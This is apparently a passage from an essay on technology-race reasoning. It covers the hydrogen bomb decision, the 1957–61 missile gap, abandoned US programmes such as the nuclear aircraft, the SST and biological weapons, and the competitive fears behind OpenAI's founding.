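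York's argument makes it very hard to defend the claim that waiting would have been a disaster. It is weaker as a criticism of Truman, who could not have known how long either side would need. In January 1950 nobody in the United States knew how to build a Super, and the Soviets might have found a working design sooner. York's worst case also assumes that the Americans would have recognised what the layer cake was and responded at once, though they probably would have.

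Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, accepts York's technical case but thinks no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had appeared to break through first. He thinks Truman was right given the choice his advisers presented, but that they left out an option. The United States could have proposed a ban on large thermonuclear tests and monitored it with the same methods that had detected the Soviet test in August. Research would have continued, so if the Soviets had cheated, the Americans would have been in roughly York's worst case.

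Acheson's advisers had considered a much slower kind of negotiation. A draft report in the Foreign Service Journal estimated that talks on controlling all atomic energy would probably take at least a year and a half to two years, and warned that such a delay would make the Soviets more likely to get the weapon first. A test ban would have been far simpler. Stalin might still have refused it, but the United States would have lost little by offering it.

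### Threat, politics and the loss frame

The advocates talked constantly about losing, and some of what they wrote dates from before the decision. Strauss's memo about staying ahead is good evidence that he took an American lead as his reference point. The minutes from 1945 also support this, though less strongly. The military had also given surprisingly little thought to what the hydrogen bomb was for. When General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, met the advisory committee in October 1949, he said that its chief value was "psychological", and the Pentagon completed its study of possible targets only later. This is consistent with officials mainly wanting to avoid being behind. But Bradley may instead have been describing deterrence, which works by influencing an opponent's mind.

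York's worst case shows how much can depend on the reference point. If the United States had waited, it would have given up a three-year lead and might have fallen five months behind. It would also have kept a nuclear deterrent throughout and ended up roughly level in superbombs. Both descriptions are accurate, and a cabinet would plausibly react differently to them, but nobody gave Truman the second one with dates.

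Risk seeking in losses still explains Truman's choice poorly, because it isn't clear that building was the gamble. The advisory committee thought it was, since a world with hydrogen bombs might destroy itself. The Joint Chiefs thought the gamble was holding back, because a programme costing $100 million to $200 million would insure the country against a Soviet monopoly. If Truman saw the options as they did, a taste for risk would have made him more willing to abstain. Loss aversion fits his decision better, but ordinary prudence fits it equally well if he believed the Chiefs.

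Domestic politics also pushed Truman towards building the bomb, regardless of how the options were worded. Acheson was already under attack for "losing" China to the Communists. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told Truman that at least one Democrat on the committee was threatening to raise the matter on the floor. On the day of the decision, Johnson said that Congress was applying pressure and every hour counted. Galison and Bernstein conclude that Truman's choice was "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his concern about Congress and the public, and his trust in Acheson. Truman learned of the Fuchs case the day after the decision, so it cannot have been a factor, though it later helped persuade him to accelerate the programme.

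A loss frame helps most in explaining why some options dropped out of the debate. People who see second place as defeat may not ask how long they would stay behind, or whether both sides could stop short of testing. Secrecy explains the missing options at least as well. Truman had barred officials and advisers from discussing the subject in public, Kennan did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, and nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their proposal. The public might have been more open to it than Congress was. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 percent supported building the hydrogen bomb and 18 percent opposed it, but about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

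## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American officials were right to expect a Soviet hydrogen bomb, but between 1957 and 1961 much of Washington wrongly believed that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The Soviets had only a handful, and the United States was ahead. The prospect was frightening because nobody could stop an ICBM in flight, so a large Soviet force might destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate.

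### The bomber gap and Sputnik

The missile gap grew out of an earlier false alarm about bombers. In July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison bombers overhead, and Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed. In the next year's National Intelligence Estimate, a joint forecast, American intelligence agencies said the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

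CIA economists found the mistake by studying tail numbers. They saw planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The air show may also have been a trick. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that the Soviets flew the same planes past repeatedly, though Kaplan treats this as unconfirmed.

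The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. The bomber forecast had assumed that the Soviets wanted a force large enough to cripple the United States, and analysts could now keep that assumption by saying that the Soviets had switched to missiles. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially crossed out "bombers", wrote in "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

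On 7 November 1957, a panel under H. Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a report on surviving a nuclear war. More than 90 people had taken part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The panel concluded that American bombers would be critically vulnerable to a surprise missile attack in 1959 and 1960, according to National Security Council minutes that the human-rights group ICAAD has put online.

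### The forecasts and the actual force

In November 1957 the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. In December they revised the date to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls this the greatest overestimate of the period.

Evidence against a missile gap soon began to appear. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, had told Senator Stuart Symington that the true number was much higher. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, assured both men that it was six, but Lanphier was unconvinced. He reasoned that Convair needed at least 20 tests to make a missile reliable, so a country about to deploy hundreds must have done more than six. The reasoning was good,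 but six tests could also mean that the Soviets were not about to deploy hundreds of missiles, and Dulles and his staff came to that conclusion over the next few months.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap when he ran for re-election to the Senate in 1958, and again when he ran for president. "We are losing the satellite missile race with the Soviet Union," he said, blaming complacency and budget cuts. In October 1960 he told a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead in these decisive weapons in the early 1960s.

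Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that Dulles had briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles that July, so Kennedy was not completely uninformed. But the briefing probably didn't show him that the gap was imaginary, because the CIA still believed in a large Soviet programme. That year it forecast 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, according to its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). When Kennedy asked how American missiles compared, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department.

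The August 1960 estimate appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. In it, the agencies conceded that they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. They also disagreed about how many launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1963. Dulles forecast 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

Better photographs ended the argument. U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956, but they had covered only part of it, and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included a suspected ICBM base at Plesetsk, and the flights ended. That August the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By the summer of 1961 analysts had found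 ICBM bases under construction and ruled out many suspected ones. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had meanwhile reported that the ICBM force barely existed.

On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The table compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers the CIA later established. Most of the figures come from a history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, in the collection edited by Bird and Bird.

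| | Joint estimate, Feb 1960 | Air Force, Feb 1960 | Army and Navy, Aug 1960 | Joint estimate, June 1961 | Joint estimate, Sept 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | a few | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | about 50 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 200 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

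In February 1960, US intelligence agencies jointly forecast how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have the following year. Their forecast was 35 to 50 times too high, and even that of the Army and Navy, the most sceptical agencies, was about 12 times too high. In September 1961, with better evidence, the agencies correctly forecast the number for mid-1963.

Published figures for the Soviet force differ because they measure different things. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives two ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter give four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. The force could hardly have shrunk from four to two and then grown back to four in that time, so the higher figure may include launch pads at the Tyuratam test range. The figure of ten was an estimate, not a count. The agencies' planning assumption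 for January 1960 was "a few—say 10", and ten was also the low end of the estimated range in September 1961.

The United States was not behind the Soviet Union, whichever count one uses. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the Soviets' first, and the Arms Control Association finds that the United States never had fewer deployed than the Soviets.

### How the analysts went wrong

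The forecasters had little evidence about Soviet plans, so they reasoned from what Soviet factories could produce. They estimated the floor space of missile plants, assumed that workers would get faster with practice, and added more plants to the estimate once the first reached full speed. To turn this estimate of how many missiles the Soviets could build into a forecast, they had to assume that the Soviets wanted to build that many. The same step matters in estimates of Chinese AI capacity.

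Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, told Congress in January 1960 that the new estimate was the first to forecast what the Soviets probably would do rather than what they could do. It still forecast 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so analysts expected them to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was a poor weapon because it was enormous, needed elaborate launch facilities, and could not hold its fuel for long. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few while they developed something better. In 1961 Cabell told the White House, in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*, that the Soviets could have deployed considerably more but had chosen not to. The analysts may therefore have been roughly right about Soviet capacity but wrong about how the Soviets would use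 it.

Estimators also had trouble drawing conclusions from missing evidence. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, thought a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, yet nobody could see signs of anything on that scale. In April 1960 a group from several agencies reported that Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, according to the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. Estimators still reasoned that a lack of firm evidence for deployment did not mean there was none.

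The absence of evidence of Soviet ICBM bases should still have lowered the estimate. Suppose the Soviets had 150 launchers in groups of eight, or about 19 bases, and photographs had covered a random fifth of the likely territory. The chance of missing every base would be 0.8 to the power of 19, or about 1.4 percent. The real search was less conclusive because coverage wasn't random and analysts didn't yet know what an ICBM base looked like. Army intelligence made the same basic objection in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, arguing that much of the evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

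Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. He announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. He also boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that what mattered was "that Americans believed in our power". Naftali says Soviet records show that the country's leaders feared an American attack and wanted to spend more on consumer goods. They accepted being behind for a few years and used the boasts to hide this.

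High estimates of Soviet missiles were useful in Washington too. The higher the estimate, the more bombers and missiles the Air Force could request, both to attack the Soviet missiles and to replace its own losses. Lanphier's company stood to sell more missiles, and Symington was preparing to run for president. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they gained from low estimates. Many officials dismissed the two services' forecasts for that reason, according to Kaplan, but those forecasts were the closest to the truth.

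The Air Force's influence explains only part of the overestimate. Its figure for mid-1961 was 185 missiles, within the range that the other agencies accepted. The CIA had no missile program to promote and had already embarrassed the Air Force over the bomber gap, yet it shared most of the error. Kaplan attributes this to the belief, held by almost everyone in American intelligence, that the Soviets were seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. A forecast of a dozen missiles would have contradicted this belief.

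British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately, largely because they started from different assumptions. A large overestimate was therefore avoidable even with poor evidence. But the British were not better forecasters in general, since for most of the period they did relatively badly on medium-range missiles, which could reach Britain. The American estimate for those missiles in June 1961 was almost unchanged in the September revision.

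### What the two presidents did

Eisenhower resisted most of the pressure. In 1958 he asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the forecast had rested on a second bomber factory that never existed and on false assumptions about production, which made Eisenhower doubt the missile gap too. Eisenhower did not adopt the Gaither panel's full programme, which included a network of shelters. According to Security Council minutes, also from ICAAD, it would have produced a deficit of $36 billion over five years. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reports that his administration refused to enlarge the missile programme on the grounds that American forces could already "destroy everything."

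Eisenhower refused some demands, but after Sputnik his government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Political pressure also helped persuade him to resume the U-2 flights, and Parkinson and Potter consider the loss of a U-2 in May 1960 a direct result of the missile gap controversy.

Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that he saw no missile gap. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* covers the embarrassment that followed. The intelligence agencies did not agree with him until September, when they issued a new estimate. Two days later, on 23 September 1961, in a memorandum reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961), McNamara recommended buying more missiles and aircraft.

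Some of Kennedy's advisers noticed the contradiction. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reported that the military services thought McNamara's programme too small and that some of the president's staff thought it too big. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, argued that planners had based the numbers on exaggerated intelligence and that a force of that size might provoke a Soviet build-up. His objections had little effect, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, and the administration settled on 1,200 ICBMs, compared with the 91 launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1963.

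The Minuteman, a smaller missile that the Air Force could keep in underground silos, made up most of the planned force. A later staff comment in the State Department records suggests that McNamara's numbers may have been the minimum the services would accept, because the numbers stayed the same while his arguments for them changed. If so, he had held the services back. According to the military historian John Gresham, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, had wanted 10,000 Minutemen, and the United States built about a tenth as many.

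A large force could be reasonable even without a missile gap, because McNamara needed enough missiles to retaliate after a Soviet attack and had to plan years ahead. In the September estimate, analysts still judged that the Soviets wanted several hundred ICBM launchers. But these reasons don't explain why the number was 1,200, which probably had more to do with bargaining with the services than with any estimate of the threat.

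### The Soviet build-up and Cuba

The Soviet build-up that Kaysen feared did happen, although this doesn't prove the American programme caused it. By October 1972 the Soviets had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to an intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that American forecasters in the 1960s underestimated the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments. If Soviet leaders were trying to match the United States, a smaller American force might have led to a smaller Soviet one.

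The Soviets, however, had begun work on their second generation of ICBMs in about 1958, long before Kennedy's decisions. Penkovskiy warned in 1961 that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. The American programme probably had more effect on the size of the Soviet force than on the decision to build a large one. That effect can be attributed to the missile gap only to the extent that the false alarm made the American force bigger, and the 1,200 figure came after the alarm had ended.

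The link to Cuba is also indirect. In 1961 the Soviets had few missiles that could reach the United States from home, but they had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles that could reach Europe and other targets near their borders. Putting such missiles in Cuba, as Khrushchev tried to do in 1962, was a quick way to threaten American cities. He had reason to hurry once the Americans knew he was bluffing, and the columnist Joseph Alsop published the main findings of the September estimate within four days. But Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba after the failed American-backed invasion of April 1961. If the missile balance did push him towards Cuba, the real American lead was the reason, and the imaginary Soviet lead mattered mainly because he could no longer rely on it.

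### False belief, interest and loss framing

False beliefs about Soviet missile numbers explain most of the alarm over the missile gap. Anyone who expected 200 Soviet ICBMs in 1961, and knew that American bombers sat on a few dozen unprotected bases, had good reason to be alarmed whether they thought in terms of gains or losses. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the Air Force, tried to be careful by testing their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles. They didn't know that some agencies expected 50, because from 1959 they saw only the Air Force's numbers. Better information would have helped them more than a different framing of the choice.

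Self-interest explains why the belief spread and why some people held on to it. The Air Force still claimed in September 1961 that the Soviets had about 50 launchers, and Kennedy gained votes by saying that the country was losing. It is harder to show that anyone was dishonest. In a recording played at a JFK Library event, McNamara blames the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon", and Kennedy jokes that he helped spread it.

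The American decisions can be explained without risk seeking in losses. Like the Joint Chiefs in the hydrogen bomb debate, anyone who believed the forecasts could see building as insurance and holding back as the gamble. Kennedy's talk of losing the race was a loss frame, and it may have won over voters who would have ignored a plea for a larger nuclear force. But there is no good evidence that it changed his own view of the options.

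Khrushchev fits the theory better. He was behind and could either admit it or bluff, and bluffing risked provoking the United States into a build-up that would leave him further behind. His choice to bluff looks like a gamble to avoid a sure loss. But the bluff also cost little, which left him money for other things, and it worked for about four years, so a leader who weighed losses and gains equally might have done the same.

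September 1961 came close to testing how much the false belief mattered, because the estimate of Soviet missiles fell sharply while the people and the weapons stayed the same. If fear of a missile gap had been the main reason for the American programme, the programme should have shrunk sharply too. Instead, the administration argued about its size and settled on a large one. Perhaps officials had come to see a big lead as normal, so that giving it up would have felt like a loss. There is more direct evidence that the armed services would not accept a smaller programme.

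Many people who worked on the estimates saw them as reasonable caution, and Bird and Bird call them "reasonable, although erroneous". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the National Intelligence Estimates, described the evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal" in a briefing note he drafted in February 1961. He would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt the threat was too serious to leave them out. Underestimating it could have been fatal, while overestimating it would mostly waste money. Kennedy made a similar argument when he said he wanted the country "to err on the side of security."

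This is a good argument for preparing for 200 missiles but a weaker defence of the forecast. With so little evidence, analysts should have given a wide range that allowed for a real possibility that the Soviets had only a handful of launchers. A president could still have planned for the top of that range. The lowest figure in the February 1960 range was 140, which was overconfident and kept policymakers from seeing the possibility that turned out to be true. It also isn't clear that overestimating was the safe mistake, if it contributed to the flight on which a U-2 was lost and might have encouraged the Soviets to build more missiles.

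In a November 1968 talking paper, the CIA maintained that its estimates "contributed to" the crisis but did not cause it. It blamed the impression that Soviet rockets made on everyone, and the public habit of comparing forecasts of Soviet missiles with American plans. The agency was defending its own record, but it was partly right. Sputnik would have frightened Americans without any estimate. The estimates were also secret and did not compare the two sides, as Kennedy discovered when he asked Dulles for a comparison. Politicians and journalists made that comparison, but the false figure for Soviet missiles came from the intelligence agencies.

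## Programmes stopped although a rival might continue

The race argument succeeded with the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the missile build-up of the early 1960s. Someone who studied only those cases might conclude that it always succeeds, and couldn't tell what made it persuasive. This section therefore looks at programmes that the United States stopped even though a rival might have continued.

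There are probably more abandoned technologies than most people realise. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas writes that people remember frightening new weapons but mostly forget the ones nobody built. When people hear of an abandoned technology, they tend to assume it could never have worked. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, mainly because most of the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

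But a list of abandoned technologies can also mislead. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis, and his published examples include French hovertrains and early electric cars, which nobody had to resist fear of an enemy to give up. Cases with a real or supposed rival are more informative.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The American military began investigating nuclear-powered flight in 1946, hoping for a bomber that could stay in the air far longer than one burning ordinary fuel. In an early study, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that nuclear flight was possible but warned that newer technology would probably make such aircraft obsolete, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025).

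Between 1955 and 1957, the Air Force flew modified B-36 bombers 47 times to test radiation shielding. The bombers carried a small reactor that did not power them. The CIA's *Swallow and Caspian Sea* reports that Soviet intelligence judged one of these flights a success and that the American tests significantly influenced Soviet weapons planners.

On 1 December 1958, Aviation Week (1958) reported that the Soviets were already flight-testing a nuclear bomber. According to Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*, hundreds of American newspapers picked up the story, and some reported that Air Force officers had confirmed it. No such bomber existed, and Aviation Week's later retrospective, *1958*, called the story an elaborate hoax. Ingenium speculates that some of the details may have come from a secret CIA bulletin about a new Soviet jet, or from a briefing by General Electric, which was developing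 an American nuclear engine.

The false report may have helped to extend American funding for a few more years, as the retrospective says, but it did not get the aircraft built. The Air Force had asked for $146.7 million for the 1960 budget year to prepare for test flights. By 27 November 1958, four days before the article appeared, the Defense Department had rejected the flight tests and set the budget at $75 million, according to a 1963 audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO). In February 1959 the congressional committee on atomic energy protested that the delays threatened national security and "world confidence in America's scientific capabilities", but the Defense Department still did not approve flight tests.

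The military also struggled to say what the aircraft was for. The Air Force wanted a missile-carrying bomber that could stay airborne. But in June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had called a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb intolerable, said they could not establish a military requirement for a nuclear aircraft. They still thought it had considerable potential and favoured an early flight.

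The Pentagon's director of research and engineering disagreed about the early flight, concluding in July 1959 that no reasonable programme could produce a useful aircraft before about 1970 and that hurrying had made matters worse. The programme had spent most of its roughly $900 million looking for "short cuts to early flight", and only a small fraction on the high-performance reactor that a useful aircraft would need. Even so, the programme was still at least four years away from an engine that could "just barely fly".

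President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme in March 1961. By then it had cost about $1.04 billion, and no plane had flown on nuclear power. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (Kennedy, 1961), he estimated that a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion, and called the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future "very remote". In the same message, he asked for $1.34 billion to expand the Polaris missile programme, including ten more submarines.

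Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and he told Congress in this message that the United States had not led the world in missile strength. A leader who says his country is behind may still reject a weapon that might help it catch up. Kennedy could instead buy missiles, which were cheaper and worked. He also said it was time to "cut our losses", treating the first billion as gone. In prospect theory, someone who still counts that billion as a loss to recover may be tempted to gamble a second.

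Aircraft and engine manufacturers responded with "howls of consternation", according to Time's *Grounded by the Budget*, but there is little evidence that stopping harmed the United States militarily. The Soviets flew a modified Tu-95 bomber with a reactor on board in the early 1960s, but their research effectively ended within a few years because long-range missiles had made the idea obsolete. Kennedy also moved research on reactors and heat-resistant materials to the Atomic Energy Commission, so the United States kept some of the knowledge it would have needed to restart.

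### The supersonic airliner

While the United States was developing its supersonic transport (SST), Britain and France were building Concorde, and the Soviet Union was building the Tu-144, the first supersonic airliner to fly. Aviation Week (1963) reported that foreign competition was already speeding up the American project. Airlines ordered 122 of the American aircraft, according to the history site HistoryLink.

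President Nixon appealed to national greatness and the need to "maintain technological leadership" (Nixon, in *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*). He promised that the supersonic transport would not go into production until all environmental concerns were resolved. This was a milder form of the race argument, since losing would hurt the country's sales and prestige but not its security.

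The opponents objected to the aircraft itself, so they didn't need to show that the rivals would fail. Senator William Proxmire warned that the aircraft would thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*. Others objected to the noise and the rising cost. Boeing's first design, with wings that changed position in flight, had also proved too heavy and complex.

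In March 1971 the administration wanted $290 million for two prototypes, and Nixon telephoned undecided members of Congress. The House of Representatives rejected the money by 215 votes to 204 on a roll call, and the Senate followed on 24 March by 51 to 46. The government had already spent about $860 million over seven years, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*. If three senators and six representatives had switched sides, the race argument would have prevailed again. The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported that an attempt to revive the project in May failed by a wider margin, 58 votes to 37.

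Stopping led to 7,500 layoffs during a recession in the aerospace industry, but the rivals gained little from being first. In 1976 the Senate voted on whether to keep Concorde out of American airports. The League of Conservation Voters objected in *Concorde (SST) Landing* (1976) that supersonic aircraft made five times the noise of the largest ordinary airliners and used three times as much fuel per passenger. The League was campaigning against Concorde, but the aircraft's poor sales suggest that airlines had doubts too. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. The Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year, in 1977 and 1978.

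The planned American aircraft had 300 seats, many more than Concorde, so it might have been more economical, but it would still have faced similar complaints about noise and fuel. Its supporters correctly predicted that rivals would build their aircraft but overestimated how much this would matter.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. His administration described the weapons as unpredictable and of little military use, and the country already had a nuclear deterrent. But low value can't be the whole explanation, because the programme had just "reached fruition" after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology.

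Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The final American and Soviet text left out the British draft's on-site inspections and its ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

A few months earlier, Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including reserve plants that could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. By 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them.

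Anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviets would continue their biological weapons programme was right. But Soviet officials also heard a race argument about the United States, and its central claim was false. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces that argument largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted money to catch up with the West after the Soviet state had suppressed genetics for decades. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He probably told Soviet leaders that the American military was likely to use genetic engineering to create deadlier germs.

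Some officials in the Soviet defence ministry doubted that biological weapons worked, or thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the programme, probably answered them by claiming that the Americans had secretly moved their weapons work to private companies and universities. The Soviet records are still secret, so Zilinskas relies heavily on interviews with former weapons scientists and on inference.

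American intelligence may have made Smirnov's claim easier to believe. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army continued a disinformation operation in which a double agent told the Soviets that the United States had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

It is unclear how much harm this did. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history of the Soviet programme that the false stories may have led it to expand its anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews that the disinformation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since without the false stories the Soviets might still have broken the treaty but made less anthrax.

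The case is therefore a poor test of whether restraint encourages a rival to hold back. The United States had stopped, but some Soviet officials may not have believed it, and the treaty gave them no way to check. In a stag hunt, restraint that a rival cannot see does not encourage it to hold back. Inspections might not have been enough, though. Zilinskas also thinks the Soviet military was eager to copy any new Western technology and wanted a weapon that would surprise its enemies. Some former weapons scientists thought China was the main target.

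It is still debatable whether the United States lost by stopping. The Soviet Union gained weapons that NATO was poorly prepared for, and Zilinskas suggests that one possible use was to spread smallpox or plague among the survivors of a nuclear war. But Leitenberg finds that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. An American germ arsenal would have provided another way to retaliate, but it would not have protected anyone from infection. The government could also keep working on defences after it stopped the weapons programme.

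More American weapons research might even have helped the Soviets. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something the Americans had explored before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons.

The United States therefore probably lost little, although this is easier to say because there was no war. Its European allies faced more of the risk because they were within range of Soviet weapons. American and British officials pressed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991 to close the secret programme, without success. As of 2014, Russia still kept three military biological laboratories closed to outsiders.

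### What made stopping possible

In all three cases, the United States could give up the technology without giving up the wider contest. Missiles did the nuclear bomber's job, nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack, and airlines could keep flying ordinary jets. That is hardest to do with a general-purpose technology like AI, because a country that holds back could fall behind in many industries and kinds of weapon at once. A nuclear deterrent would limit the damage only if it still worked against a rival with superintelligence, which is disputed.

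Visible public costs also helped opponents of the two aircraft. The government had to keep paying for years before either could be useful, and Congress or the president could refuse. Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that past restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during development and a single institution controlled it. Both conditions hold less well for AI. Companies can sell an AI model while they work on a better one, and private investors can keep paying after a government stops. Maas thought public aversion was weaker for AI too, but he was writing in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and public aversion may have changed since.

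The biological weapons case is probably the closest to AI, because biology is also a general-purpose technology. The United States gave up its use in weapons but kept medicine, agriculture and defensive research. A government could also rule out particular uses of AI without giving up the rest. But the Soviet Union hid much of its weapons work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation, and a rival could hide forbidden AI work in ordinary data centres. Banning particular uses would also do little about the danger of losing control, which comes from building a sufficiently capable system at all.

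## The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their safety rules

People who feared that AI could be catastrophic founded both OpenAI and Anthropic. They went ahead partly because they expected someone less careful to build it if they didn't. Both companies later put versions of that argument into their safety rules.

OpenAI's founding is unusually well documented because a lawsuit made years of private messages public. Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the messages, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the trial exhibits. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

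### The fear of Google

In his May 2015 email, Altman also asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. On 24 June he sent Musk a plan for a lab of seven to ten people. Its mission would be "to create the first general AI", and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

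In May, Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first, and by June he planned for his own lab to be first. A group that only wanted to stop Google from winning could also have pushed for rules that bound every developer. Altman had a public letter about regulation in hand, but the June plan was to release it once the lab was running. The founders also talked in person, so the emails can't rule out that they considered a slower path.

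The rival was DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, which Google had bought in 2014. In November 2015 Musk suggested calling the new lab Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to The Verge. The following February he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He guessed that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would pass 10 percent within two or three years, and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". American officials used much the same rule to defend the missile estimates. Overestimating a rival can distort a decision however the options are framed.

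The founders soon applied the comparative-harm premise to one another. People who agree that the wrong person must not build AGI first can still disagree about who that person is. In a September 2017 message published by Internal Tech Emails, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", but that the company structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too.

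Hassabis had doubts about OpenAI as well. In January 2016 he warned Musk that the founders' promise to share AI openly was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever answered that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AGI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, at least for recruitment. So a principle the founders had presented as a safeguard was also helping them compete for staff.

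### The need for billions

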